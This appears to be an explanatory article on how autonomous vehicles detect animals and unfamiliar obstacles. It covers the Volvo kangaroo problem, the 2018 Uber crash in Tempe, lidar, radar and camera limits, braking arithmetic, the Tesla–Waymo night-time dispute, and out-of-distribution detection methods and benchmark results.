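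The kangaroo's calculated distance drops from 105 metres to 30 in the roughly 0.45 seconds it takes to fall back to the road, as if it were approaching at about 600 km/h. A tracking program might reject this movement as impossible and start a new track, which would also lose the animal's history.

The delay alone can cause a collision. At 60 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at seven metres per second squared needs about 28 metres to stop, so it could just stop for a kangaroo 30 metres ahead. If the car estimates that the animal is 105 metres away and does not start to react until the kangaroo lands, it will reach the kangaroo at about 32 km/h.

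Tests with moose could not have exposed this fault. *Volvo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Understand Kangaroos* (Gilboy, 2017) notes that moose stay roughly level with the surface they walk on, so an estimate based on where the animal seems to stand works well for them. The system was built on the assumption that an animal always has at least one foot on the road, which was true of every animal the engineers had tested.

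Kangaroos were also hard to recognize. Pickett said a kangaroo has quite different shapes when it is sitting, standing and moving, according to The Truth About Cars' *Defiant Kangaroos Stand Firmly in Path of Soulless, Self-Driving Future* (2017).

The World Economic Forum reported that the kangaroo system Volvo was developing combined a camera with radar. Radar measures distance without reference to the ground, and the reports don't explain why the system still had trouble judging how far away a kangaroo was. Perhaps the camera had to confirm an animal before the software acted on the radar echo, but that is a guess.

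A car built today need not assume that an animal's feet are on the ground to work out how far away it is. Lidar measures the distance to a kangaroo directly, even when it is in mid-hop. A car that relies on cameras can compare two views or several successive frames, but it still has to infer the distance, and its estimate may be wrong if the animal moves unusually.

SiliconANGLE's *Volvo’s self-driving car technology meets formidable foe in Australia’s kangaroo* (2017) reported that Volvo Australia's managing director, Kevin McCann, expected a solution by 2020. Cars24's *Mahindra’s ADAS can detect cattle, could it work for kangaroos in Australia?* describes a cattle-detection system from the Indian carmaker Mahindra, but found no confirmation that the company would offer kangaroo detection in Australia. The same article mentions Volkswagen's RooBadge, which uses sound to keep kangaroos away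 from the road rather than detecting them.

### The 2018 Uber crash

Wrongly predicting how something will move can be as serious as misjudging how far away it is. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h) with an operator behind the wheel.

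The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but never labelled her as a pedestrian.

Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It forecast an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on the label, such as following the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. That left a single position, which gives no speed, so the software usually forecast that the object would stay still. Objects labelled "other" had no goal. The software treated them as stationary and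 ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | no path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
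| 2.5 | bicycle | travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

During these seconds the woman was walking steadily across the road. People walk at about 1.4 metres a second, so even two positions half a second apart would have shown her moving about 70 centimetres sideways. The sensors supplied the positions, but the software discarded them each time it changed the label.

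The car had plenty of room to stop at first. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of collision. With the same reaction time and braking as in the kangaroo example, a car at that speed stops in about 39 metres. When the software forecast a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained, and braking alone takes 27.

Uber's software then delayed braking for another second. The company had added this delay, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software could brake fully only if that would prevent the crash, not just make it less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

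The lost history was only part of the problem. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle", but the forecast was still wrong because the software expected a bicycle in a lane to travel along it. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the design did not include "a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* states that the system could classify people as pedestrians only near a crosswalk. According to the more cautious final NTSB report, the system assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but might still predict from their speed that they would cross if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

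The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the labels, as the probable cause. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber changed the software before it resumed public testing in December 2018. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it could brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable. Uber also stopped turning off Volvo's own emergency braking when its software was driving.

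Uber replayed the crash data through a September 2018 version of its software and told the NTSB that the car would have labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and started to brake more than four seconds before impact. Uber ran this test itself, on the crash that had prompted the redesign. The new version also contained other changes, so the result does not show how much the retained history contributed.

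An animal such as a moose could have caused the same failure on that road. If its label had switched between "vehicle" and "other", the 2018 software would have discarded the record of its movement at each switch. Unlike a fixed-list detector, Uber's system had a label for unknown objects, but the label did not help because the software treated anything unknown as stationary.

### Which errors matter for braking

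A car travelling at 90 km/h towards a moose in its lane needs 57 metres to stop, assuming the same reaction time and braking as before. If its detector finds the moose at 80 metres but labels it "horse", the car can still stop with 23 metres to spare, because horses are also large and heavy and a well-designed planner would brake for either animal. If the detector finds the moose only at 40 metres, the car will hit it at about 56 km/h, even with the correct label.

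The harm from a wrong label therefore depends on what the car would have done with the right one. A car that mistakes a bear on its hind legs for a pedestrian should still be at least as cautious as it needs to be. Labelling a moose as a dog is worse if the planner assigns a low penalty to hitting dogs, and labelling it as a vehicle may be worse still. Ferreira and colleagues describe an emergency braking system that must stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A planner with that rule would slow down only slightly for the moose, and the forecasting program might predict that the moose will keep moving along the lane as a vehicle would.

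Errors in the other direction also cause problems, for instance if the system labels a peacock with its train raised as a "pedestrian" and the car brakes hard. Ferreira and colleagues reject the simple remedy of stopping for every object the sensors detect, because it would make the car almost unusable.

They also argue that unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous and familiar ones are not always safe, and they would judge a safety monitor by whether it catches wrong outputs. For braking, even that standard is too broad, because labeling a moose "horse" is wrong but may do no harm if the rest of the software can handle the error. In Uber's 2018 design, a label that switched between "horse" and "cow" could have erased the record of the moose's movement at every change, although either label would have been good enough if it had stayed the same.

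The usual way of scoring detectors does not reflect these differences. If a test's list has no animals, labeling a moose "pedestrian" lowers the score as a false detection, but missing the moose does not. An engineer who tunes a detector to improve that score will therefore tend to make it miss the moose, which would let the car drive on, even though the wrong label would make the car brake.

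## Can a car avoid something it cannot name?

A car can avoid a moose without recognising it, as long as it detects in time that something solid is in its path. Digital Trends writes that identifying a small pet at night is only part of the task, because the car must also detect that something is in the road and react quickly enough. Engineers use "occupancy" for a map of which parts of the space around the car are filled, regardless of what fills them. A car can build this map from lidar, radar or cameras, but all three have trouble with some animals.

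### How sensors find something without a label

Lidar comes closest to measuring occupancy directly. The software processes each sweep roughly as follows.

1. The lidar sends out a laser pulse in a known direction and times the reflection. A pulse that returns after 0.38 microseconds has travelled to a surface 57 metres away and back.
2. The software converts the direction and distance into a point in space, and does the same for every other pulse.
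3. It estimates where the road surface is and removes the points that lie on it.
4. It groups the remaining points that are close together and marks the space they take up as filled.
5. It marks the space between the lidar and each point as empty, because the pulse passed through it. The space behind an object remains unknown.

None of these steps needs the label "moose", but they need enough lidar points, and the number of points on an animal falls with the square of its distance. For example, if a lidar's pulses are 0.2 degrees apart in both directions, neighbouring pulses land about 20 centimetres apart at 57 metres. At that distance, a moose's body seen from the side, 2.4 metres long and a metre deep, returns about 60 points, but each leg is narrower than the gap between pulses and may return none. A peacock facing the car, 25 centimetres wide and 50 tall, returns about 23 points at 21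 metres and only three at 57. A kitten returns about three points at 21 metres, and most sweeps would miss it at 57.

The third step can also remove an animal. If the software discards everything within 20 centimetres of the estimated road surface, to allow for bumps and measurement errors, it discards a kitten 15 centimetres tall. Another common filter deletes small isolated groups of points, because rain, snow and exhaust fumes produce them, so it can also delete a kitten that appears as only three points.

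Radar sends out radio waves and uses their echoes to measure how far away an object is and how fast it is approaching. It needs no daylight, and Waymo describes its radar as effective in rain, fog and snow. But the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so at twice the distance it is a sixteenth as strong, and an animal reflects much less than a metal car. GSMinfo's *Серые котята на асфальте* mentions small animals as a particular limitation of radar. Large animals can also be hard to separate from nearby objects. A beam two degrees wide is two metres across at a distance of 57 metres, which is enough to merge a moose with the crash barrier beside it.

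Bridges, signs and drain covers also return strong radar echoes. To avoid braking for them, many driver-assistance systems have ignored echoes from objects that are not moving relative to the ground. If a car is driving at 25 metres a second, a sign ahead approaches it at that speed, and so does a moose walking straight across the road, because radar measures speed only along the line between the car and the object. The system would therefore ignore both the sign and the moose.

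A car that relies on cameras has to infer which parts of the space around it are occupied. Engineers divide that space into small cubes and train a network to estimate how likely each cube is to be filled, using the images from all the cameras together. The correct answers for training can come from a lidar on a test car or from a three-dimensional reconstruction of a recorded drive, so nobody has to name the objects. Tesla presented a network of this kind in 2022.

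Some of the information in the pictures is geometric. Two cameras 30 centimetres apart record the same moose at slightly different positions, and the shift in pixels equals focal length × separation / distance. With the 1,000-pixel focal length from the kangaroo example, a moose at 57 metres shifts by 5.3 pixels. A one-pixel error would put it at 48 or 70 metres. To measure the shift, the software needs an edge or a spot that shows up in both pictures, and a dark bear on wet asphalt may not provide one. The network then has to rely on what filled spaces usually looked like in its training data. So although an occupancy network needs no label for a bear, an unfamiliar shape can still mislead it. The map can also miss small animals, because a kitten fills only about 6 per cent of a cube 40 centimetres across.

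| Sensor | What it measures | In the dark | Where it tends to fail with animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | distance and shape | works as well as by day | few points on small or distant bodies; dark fur; filters for road surface and spray |
| Radar | distance and approach speed | works as well as by day | weak echoes; poor separation of neighbouring objects; filters for stationary objects |
| Cameras | brightness and colour | need headlights or street lighting | low contrast; uncertain distance; unfamiliar shapes |

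### How far away the car must detect an animal

A car travelling at 90 km/h, or 25 metres a second, needs 57 metres to stop. It covers 12.5 metres in the half-second before the brakes act. Braking at 7 metres per second squared then takes another 44.6 metres, which is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 25² / (2 × 7).

The same arithmetic gives the impact speed for a moose first detected at 40 metres. After the delay, 27.5 metres remain, so the car hits the moose at √(25² − 2 × 7 × 27.5) = 15.5 metres a second, or 56 km/h. Braking has removed more than 60 per cent of the car's kinetic energy, but a moose coming over the bonnet at that speed can still kill the people in the front seats.

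If a peacock steps onto a 50 km/h street, the car travels 6.9 metres during the delay and 13.8 metres while braking, so it needs about 21 metres to stop.

| First detected at | Speed at impact, moose, from 90 km/h | Speed at impact, peacock, from 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | stops in time | stops in time |
| 50 m | 36 km/h | stops in time |
| 40 m | 56 km/h | stops in time |
| 30 m | 70 km/h | stops in time |
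| 15 m | over 80 km/h | 32 km/h |
| 10 m | 90 km/h | 44 km/h |

On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance rises from 57 metres to 91. A car can compensate by slowing down. If it can reliably detect a moose only within 40 metres, it can still stop in time on a dry road at speeds up to about 73 km/h. Dipped headlights light an unlit road well for only about 50 metres, so detection range matters most for a car that relies on cameras at night.

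### Tesla's night-time limit and the dispute with Waymo

On 2 October 2026, Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin robotaxi service from 10 pm to 11 pm. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that the company was working mainly on not hitting pets in poor light, giving the example of "grey kittens on grey tarmac". OKDIARIO's *El robotaxi de Tesla en Austin ya circula hasta las 23:00* (2026) points out that Musk gave no figures and did not make clear whether the 11 pm limit depended on that work, though most reports assumed it did.

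Tesla's Robotaxi service in Austin accepted rides until midnight when it opened in June 2025, and until 2 am from that September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla adjusts one key detail of Robotaxi operations in Austin* (2025). In late August 2026, Tesla moved the last pick-up to 10 pm, as Clubic's *Elon Musk reconnaît que les Robotaxis Tesla voient mal certains animaux* (2026) reported. A Tesla employee was on board in 2025, so the later closing times that year do not show that the cars once coped better with darkness. Tesla began offering a limited number of rides without an employee in January 2026.

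Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, argues for lidar because it does not depend on outside light. Tesla dropped radar in 2021 and has never sold a car with lidar. According to Popa (2026), in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*, Waymo's sixth-generation cars carry 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, and its roughly 4,000 driverless vehicles run around the clock. Waymo says its cars have independent backup systems that can slow or stop the car if the main system does not respond to an object. It gives pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles as examples, but no animals.

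Lidar would make grey kittens easier to detect. Dark fur reflects less of the laser pulse, however, so Clubic overstates the case when it writes that the colour of a cat's coat makes no difference to a lidar. A kitten also returns few points whatever its colour. Globes' *האתגר המפתיע של המונית האוטונומית של מאסק* adds that lidar and radar do not remove the risk to animals, since the Waymo that killed KitKat had both.

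In *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, Potter quotes Musk's reply to the case for lidar, which was that visible-light cameras can see very well in the dark "when the AI is doing the photon count". The claim has some merit. Light arrives as separate photons, and if a pixel collects 100 on average, the count varies randomly by about ten, the square root of 100. Suppose the road gives 100 photons per pixel and the kitten 110. In a single pixel, the difference is no larger than the random variation. But at 21 metres, a kitten covers about 34 pixels of the camera in the earlier example. Averaging over them reduces the variation to under two photons, which makes a difference of ten easy to detect.

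The calculation assumes that the road is evenly grey, but real roads have patches and tar seams, which may differ from the surrounding tarmac by more than the kitten does. A network that works from photon counts would detect the seams as well as the kitten, and would have to tell them apart by shape or movement. If the fur is exactly as bright as the tarmac, the photon count doesn't help distinguish the two. Tesla's manuals warn that dim light can impair what the cameras record, according to Globes.

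Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, has argued that the safety of camera-only systems stops improving too early, no matter how much they drive and train. He has a commercial interest in that view, as Tesla's Elon Musk has in the opposite one. OKDIARIO notes that neither Waymo nor Tesla has published data comparing the two approaches on small animals at night.

By 12 October, Musk had called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" while promoting a Tesla update meant to detect animals in difficult night-time conditions (Price, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*, 2026). He claimed that Tesla had solved the problem but gave no data and no date for the update, according to Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026), a repost of a Daily Mail story. A year earlier, days after KitKat's death, he had written that "many pets will be saved by autonomy" (quoted in TMZ's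 *Elon Musk Says Pets Will Be 'Saved' by Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025).

Ghanamma gives the crash reports behind the argument. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Waymo reported at least nine crashes involving animals, and Tesla reported one, with a supervised robotaxi. These totals are little evidence that Tesla's cars are better, because Waymo's drive so much more. Waymo's total rose from about 220 million driverless miles at the end of March 2026 to 271 million in June (Infobae's *En video*, 2026, for the second figure). That is about 50 million miles in three months, so nine reports over a year that includes those months come to fewer than one per five million miles. Tesla had driven only 3.1 million miles without an employee on board by 18 October. At Waymo's rate, it would more likely than not have had no reportable animal crash over that distance.

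Tesla has since dropped the night-time limit. It first moved Austin's closing time to midnight. TecnoAndroid's *Tesla Cybercab ad Austin* reported that the company expected round-the-clock service to come with version 15 of its driving software, whose network would be about ten times as large. On 12 November, Tesla announced that its robotaxis were running 24 hours a day in every city they serve. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) links the longer hours to a software upgrade. Tesla did not say how many cars would run at night or whether all of them would run without an employee, according to Tesla Mag's *Le Robotaxi de Tesla roule désormais 24 heures sur 24* (2026).

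The longer hours show that Tesla is now willing to drive at night, but a test would be stronger evidence. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) summarises the company's safety report, which lists 862,000 night-time miles up to 18 October and no people injured in collisions where the robotaxi made first contact. The summary gives no figure for animals. Tesla has also published a video of its cars meeting loose pets, but it chose which clips to show. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that in December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles without breaking the figure down.

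An American safety investigation of Tesla is unlikely to settle the matter. Potter writes that it overlaps directly with the problem of detecting pets. But according to OKDIARIO's description of the regulator's letter, the investigation concerns how the driver-assistance system handles glare, fog and dust. The description does not mention pets, and it treats darkness as something headlights can deal with.

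### The cost of braking for everything

Plastic bags, blowing leaves and steam from a drain also occupy space, and they can return as many lidar points as a small animal. If a car brakes for all of them, even a low error rate produces many false stops. If a program checks the lane ahead ten times a second and wrongly reports an obstacle once in a million checks, one car would make a false stop about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would make about 1,440 false stops a day.

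Engineers can require an obstacle to appear in three successive checks before the car brakes. This removes most momentary errors but delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 90 km/h travels five metres. It does little to prevent braking for steam, which is still there at the next check.

Comparing sensors helps more. Radio waves pass through steam and thin plastic with little reflection, so a cloud that returns lidar points but no radar echo is probably harmless. This can fail with a kitten, whose radar echo may also be too weak to register. Popa reports Musk's argument that lidar and radar make a car less safe through "sensor contention", meaning that the sensors disagree and the software has to choose between them. The problem is real, but removing lidar and radar also removes evidence that might confirm or correct a doubtful camera picture.

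Braking for a false detection can injure people if another vehicle is close behind. Suppose two vehicles are travelling at 90 km/h, one second apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the car in front brakes at 7 metres per second squared and the driver behind then brakes just as hard, the second vehicle hits the first about three seconds after the first began braking, with a speed difference of 38 km/h. Popa reports two fatal crashes in the United States in October 2025 in which a Tesla Model 3 stopped in a traffic lane and was hit from behind. He does not establish that a false detection caused either stop, but the crashes show the danger of stopping unexpectedly in traffic.

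Braking gently at first reduces this risk. If the car in front slows at only 3 metres per second squared, the same driver behind never gets closer than about 19 metres. Gentle braking also gives the sensors more time. Suppose a car at 90 km/h detects an unclear shape 80 metres ahead and needs one more second, after its usual delay, to identify it as a moose. If the car keeps its speed during that second and then brakes hard, it hits the moose at about 20 km/h, but if it brakes gently during that second and then hard, it stops with nine metres to spare. If the shape turns out to be steam, the passengers notice only a slight loss of speed.

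### When a name still matters

An occupancy map gives an object's size and position, and a series of maps gives its speed. Mass is harder to estimate. A large cardboard box may be empty or contain a washing machine, and a peacock with its train raised takes up as much of the lane as a much heavier animal. The difference matters only when the car cannot stop safely, because the safest choice may then be to drive through an empty box, but never into a moose.

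A name also helps the car predict how an object will move. A car at 90 km/h takes about four seconds to stop, including the delay before braking. In that time, an animal trotting at three metres a second covers 12 metres, more than the width of most country roads. If the software assumed that every unnamed object might do this, the car would slow down for each litter bin beside the road. Uber's software in 2018 assumed that unnamed objects stay where they are, which would leave a car unprepared for a moose that steps off the verge. Even a rough label such as "animal" would let the car slow down for the moose and drive past the bin.

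The choice between braking and swerving depends partly on speed. A car that can accelerate sideways at 4 metres per second squared needs about 1.4 seconds to move two metres over and clear an animal. At 90 km/h, swerving takes 48 metres, including the half-second delay, and stopping takes 57. At 50 km/h, swerving takes about 27 metres and stopping takes 21. Swerving therefore saves distance only at the higher speed, where losing control has the worst consequences. The car also has to detect that the space beside it is empty and predict that it will stay empty, and a moose may walk into it. Braking in the lane is usually the better default, since it reduces the force of a collision even when it cannot prevent one.

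When a small animal is in the road, the least dangerous choice may be to brake lightly and accept that the car might hit it. German guidance supports this. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving, one of which gives human life priority over all other interests in an unavoidable accident. Under that rule, a car must accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to people, within the limits of the technology. A 2021 German law on driverless vehicles also makes human life the highest priority when harm is unavoidable, but it doesn't specifically mention animals.

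The rule is easy to apply to a moose, because hitting one endangers the people in the car. It is harder to apply to peacocks and cats, because the commission did not specify how much added risk to people is acceptable when braking for an animal. Almost any braking adds some risk of a rear-end crash, so a car that accepted no added risk would almost never brake for a cat. A sensible design would brake for a cat on an empty street, and brake less or not at all with a lorry close behind.

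The rule also works only if the car can tell an animal from a person. An occupancy map alone cannot distinguish a large dog from a crouching child, or a bear on its hind legs from an adult. Until the software can rule out that an object is a person, it has to plan as if it were one.

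## How can a car tell that it is looking at something unfamiliar?

A car can avoid an object it can't identify even without a warning that the object is unfamiliar. A warning would still help, because the software could then rely less on its label for the object and its forecast of the object's path, and allow for more kinds of movement. Researchers therefore compute an unfamiliarity score, which should be high for inputs unlike the training data and low for the rest. When the score passes a threshold, the software raises an alarm.

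Engineers usually set the threshold using recordings of familiar traffic. If 5 per cent of familiar inputs score above it, the false alarm rate is 5 per cent, at least on roads like those in the recordings. A good scoring method puts most moose, bears and peacocks above that threshold.

### Scores from the network's own output

The simplest score uses the highest probability that the network gives to any label:

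unfamiliarity = 1 − highest probability.

The moose that a network labelled "horse" with 69 per cent confidence gets an unfamiliarity score of 0.31, while a horse labelled with 98 per cent confidence gets 0.02. But softmax forces a choice among the listed labels, so an animal that fits one label poorly and the others even worse can also get a low score.

Energy avoids this by using the raw scores themselves. It is the natural logarithm of their summed exponentials:

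energy = log(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ).

Suppose a horse, which the network did train on, gets raw scores exactly eight points higher than the moose's.

| Animal | Raw scores for horse, cow, dog, pedestrian | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moose | 4, 3, 1, 0.5 | 69% | 4.4 |
| Horse | 12, 11, 9, 8.5 | 69% | 12.4 |

The extra eight points cancel out of the probabilities but remain in the energy, so a threshold of 8 would separate the two animals. Low energy indicates an unfamiliar object. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts a minus sign in front of the formula, so that the score rises with unfamiliarity.

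Energy helps only if unfamiliar objects get low raw scores, and ordinary training does not guarantee that. Training rewards the network for correct probabilities, so it does not directly set the overall level of the raw scores. That level tends to be high when an image contains many features the network has learned to use, and a moose shares many features with a horse. If a moose got raw scores of 11, 6, 2 and 1, its energy would be 11.0 and the car would treat the moose as familiar.

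The typical score also varies between familiar classes. Li and colleagues point out that roads and buildings supply most of the points in lidar data and bicycles very few, and that a fixed scoring formula works for the common classes but fails on the rare ones. The car might therefore flag an ordinary cyclist as unfamiliar. To correct this, they multiply the score by a weight that the network learns from the typical pattern of raw scores for each class.

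### Distance from the training examples

Before a network computes raw scores, it turns each region of an image into a list of numbers called features. Regions that look alike to the network have similar features, so a program can measure how far a new region lies from the training examples. For features z and the nearest stored example k, the distance is

√((z₁ − k₁)² + (z₂ − k₂)² + … + (zₙ − kₙ)²).

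PixOOD, one of the strongest methods on road scenes, builds on this idea. De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*. The method divides a picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and condenses the training patches of each class into 1,000 typical examples. For each new patch, it measures the distance to the nearest example of each class and combines that distance with the raw score for the class. It then calculates what share of the class's own training patches fit no better. The unfamiliarity score is one minus the largest of these shares. If a patch of moose flank fits "pedestrian" only as well as the worst 2 per cent of real pedestrian patches, and fits every other class even less well, it scores 0.98.

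In *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, a master's thesis with Volvo Cars, Chen and Wang (2025) tried a simpler version on images from CARLA, a driving simulator. They measured distance in a hidden layer of a detector and found that detection got worse as the distance grew. The distance also distinguished unrelated animal pictures from the street scenes. That is easier than noticing a moose at the edge of an otherwise familiar road, and they did not test the monitor in real traffic.

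### Disagreement among networks

Another approach is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. Training pushes them towards the same answers on familiar inputs, but nothing makes them agree on a moose. To measure their disagreement, researchers use entropy, −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ), which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when the labels share it equally:

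disagreement = entropy of the average answer − average entropy of the separate answers.

Suppose two networks choose between "horse" and "cow". If both give 50 per cent to each label, probably because the picture is blurred, the entropy of their average answer equals the average entropy of their separate answers, so the disagreement is zero. If one network is certain of "horse" and the other of "cow", the average is again 50 per cent each, with an entropy of 0.69, but each separate answer has an entropy of zero, so the disagreement is 0.69. The formula therefore separates model uncertainty from noise in the input, even though the average probabilities are the same in both cases.

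Five networks need about five times the computing of one. Dropout, a substitute that needs less computing, runs one network several times with random parts switched off. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that such approximations are either still too slow for a moving vehicle or too unreliable for safety. They also cite tests in which several monitoring methods did much worse than the original papers had reported.

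Networks that learned from the same pictures can also make the same mistake, such as all labelling the moose "horse". Bogdoll (2025), in *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, reduced this risk by comparing two models that had learned the same task by different methods. The models' disagreements revealed whole categories of failure, most often in situations that looked normal. Disagreement can therefore be a useful sign of error even when nothing strange is on the road, but an engineer who uses it to detect unfamiliar animals will also get many alarms about other things.

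### Training with stand-ins

A network can also learn to recognize unfamiliar objects from examples. Nobody can collect every strange object, so researchers use stand-ins. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the usual method for camera images, which is to cut objects out of COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and paste them into Cityscapes street scenes. Training then raises the unfamiliarity score on the pasted objects and lowers it everywhere else. COCO includes bears, horses and birds. A network trained on those cut-outs may detect a bear well, but that would be little evidence that it can detect a moose.

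Pasted objects also differ from the street around them in lighting and sharpness. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, argue that networks learn to detect the foreign texture instead of the misplaced object. They therefore moved objects already in Cityscapes scenes onto the road and discarded the implausible results, which left more than 6,000 training pictures. An object's position alone can make it dangerous, as when a rubbish bin is in a lane instead of on the pavement.

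For lidar, Li and colleagues make stand-ins for unfamiliar objects by raising patches of the measured road surface into smooth random bumps. In one of their examples, an ordinary model labelled an armchair on the road as "road", while their model gave it a high unfamiliarity score. They put less trust in the unlabelled objects left over in driving data, because those are mostly bins, parking meters and lamps, which a network could memorise. It is uncertain whether training on bumps helps a model recognise a moose as unfamiliar, because a bump rises out of the road and most of a moose stands well above it.

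### Scoring every pixel

Most tests for road scenes score each pixel for unfamiliarity, flag the pixels that score above a threshold, and report two measures, average precision (AP) and FPR95. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an unfamiliar object. AP averages this share as the threshold drops from flagging almost nothing to flagging every unfamiliar pixel, and a perfect score is 100 per cent. FPR95 is the share of familiar pixels wrongly flagged when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, so lower is better.

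SegmentMeIfYouCan is the best-known benchmark, and its correct answers are secret. Its anomaly track tests detection of unusual objects in general, and its obstacle track tests detection of things lying on the road ahead. RoadAnomaly is a smaller collection of unusual road scenes, some with animals. The table gives results, in percent, from the comparison by Mu and colleagues, whose own method is LARAD.

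| Method | Year | Anomaly track, AP | Anomaly track, FPR95 | Obstacle track, AP | Obstacle track, FPR95 | RoadAnomaly, AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | 2022 | 49.1 | 40.8 | 5.0 | 12.7 | 45.1 |
| UEM | 2025 | 95.6 | 4.7 | 94.4 | 0.10 | 92.9 |
| OoDDINO | 2025 | 85.6 | 7.7 | 94.5 | 0.05 | 87.1 |
| PixOOD | 2026 | 68.9 | 54.3 | 88.9 | 0.30 | 96.4 |
| LARAD | 2026 | 96.6 | 2.5 | 90.6 | 0.07 | 94.1 |

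MultiShiftSeg has the highest AP on the obstacle track in this comparison, at 95.3. Progress since 2022 has been fast, but no method is best on every benchmark. PixOOD has the best AP on RoadAnomaly, yet on the anomaly track it wrongly flags more than half of the familiar pixels when set to catch 95 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. On small obstacles from another benchmark, Fishyscapes, PixOOD reaches an AP of 93.6 and LARAD 77.8. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weakness there to its reliance on scene layout. A high score on one benchmark therefore doesn't reliably predict how a method would handle a moose on a forest road.

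These benchmarks also leave out much of each image. Lost and Found, a set of street scenes with small objects on the road, normally counts only the pixels on the road and pavement. De Martino and colleagues tested a version of PixOOD on those pixels and then on the whole image. AP fell from 87.5 to 0.2 per cent, and FPR95 rose from 1.8 to 70.5 per cent. AP fell partly because the obstacles make up a smaller share of the whole image. FPR95 does not depend on that share, so its rise means that the model flagged far more of the buildings, trees and sky. Some of the things it flagged may have been unusual, but a car does not need to be warned about them.

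A moose usually stands beside the road before it steps onto it. Software that ignores every alarm from outside the road would miss this early warning, but responding to all of them would mean dealing with false alarms that the standard benchmark leaves out. The car must also find the edge of the road itself, which annotators have already marked in the benchmark, and an animal standing across the edge makes that harder.

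Computing speed matters less than it did. De Martino and colleagues raised PixOOD from about four pictures a second to 75 on a computer small enough to install in a car. But they shrank the pictures to 640 pixels across, while the road results above come from pictures 2,048 pixels across. With the 1,000-pixel focal length from the kangaroo example, a moose 2.4 metres long and 57 metres away covers about 42 pixels of the width of a 1,600-pixel-wide picture. Shrinking that picture to 640 pixels across reduces the moose to 17 pixels, little more than the width of one of PixOOD's patches.

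### Lidar points and three-dimensional boxes

Research on unfamiliar objects in lidar data started later. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) lists animals among the unexpected things on roads and describes the lidar work as limited, with no dedicated benchmark. Nekrasov and colleagues provided one the same year with *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025), a set of lidar recordings of real objects on roads in which every point has a label.

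The simple scores do badly on STU. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) lists results for one standard lidar network. Using the network's highest raw score as the signal gives an AP of 2.0 per cent, dropout gives 0.2 per cent, and a group of networks gives 6.9 per cent. LIDO, a method designed for lidar, reaches 27.5 per cent, and ReinSeg, which adds evidence from eight cameras, reaches 35.7 per cent. Li and colleagues report 61.3 per cent, but on STU's separate test recordings, so the figures are not directly comparable.

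When ReinSeg is set to catch 95 per cent of the points on unfamiliar objects, it also wrongly flags 10.6 per cent of normal points (its FPR95). Only 87,499 of the roughly 194 million points in the 1,960 sweeps belong to unfamiliar objects, so this rate produces 20.55 million false detections. Each sweep has about 10,500 of them on average, compared with about 42 correct detections. Nearly all of the false detections are on the road surface.

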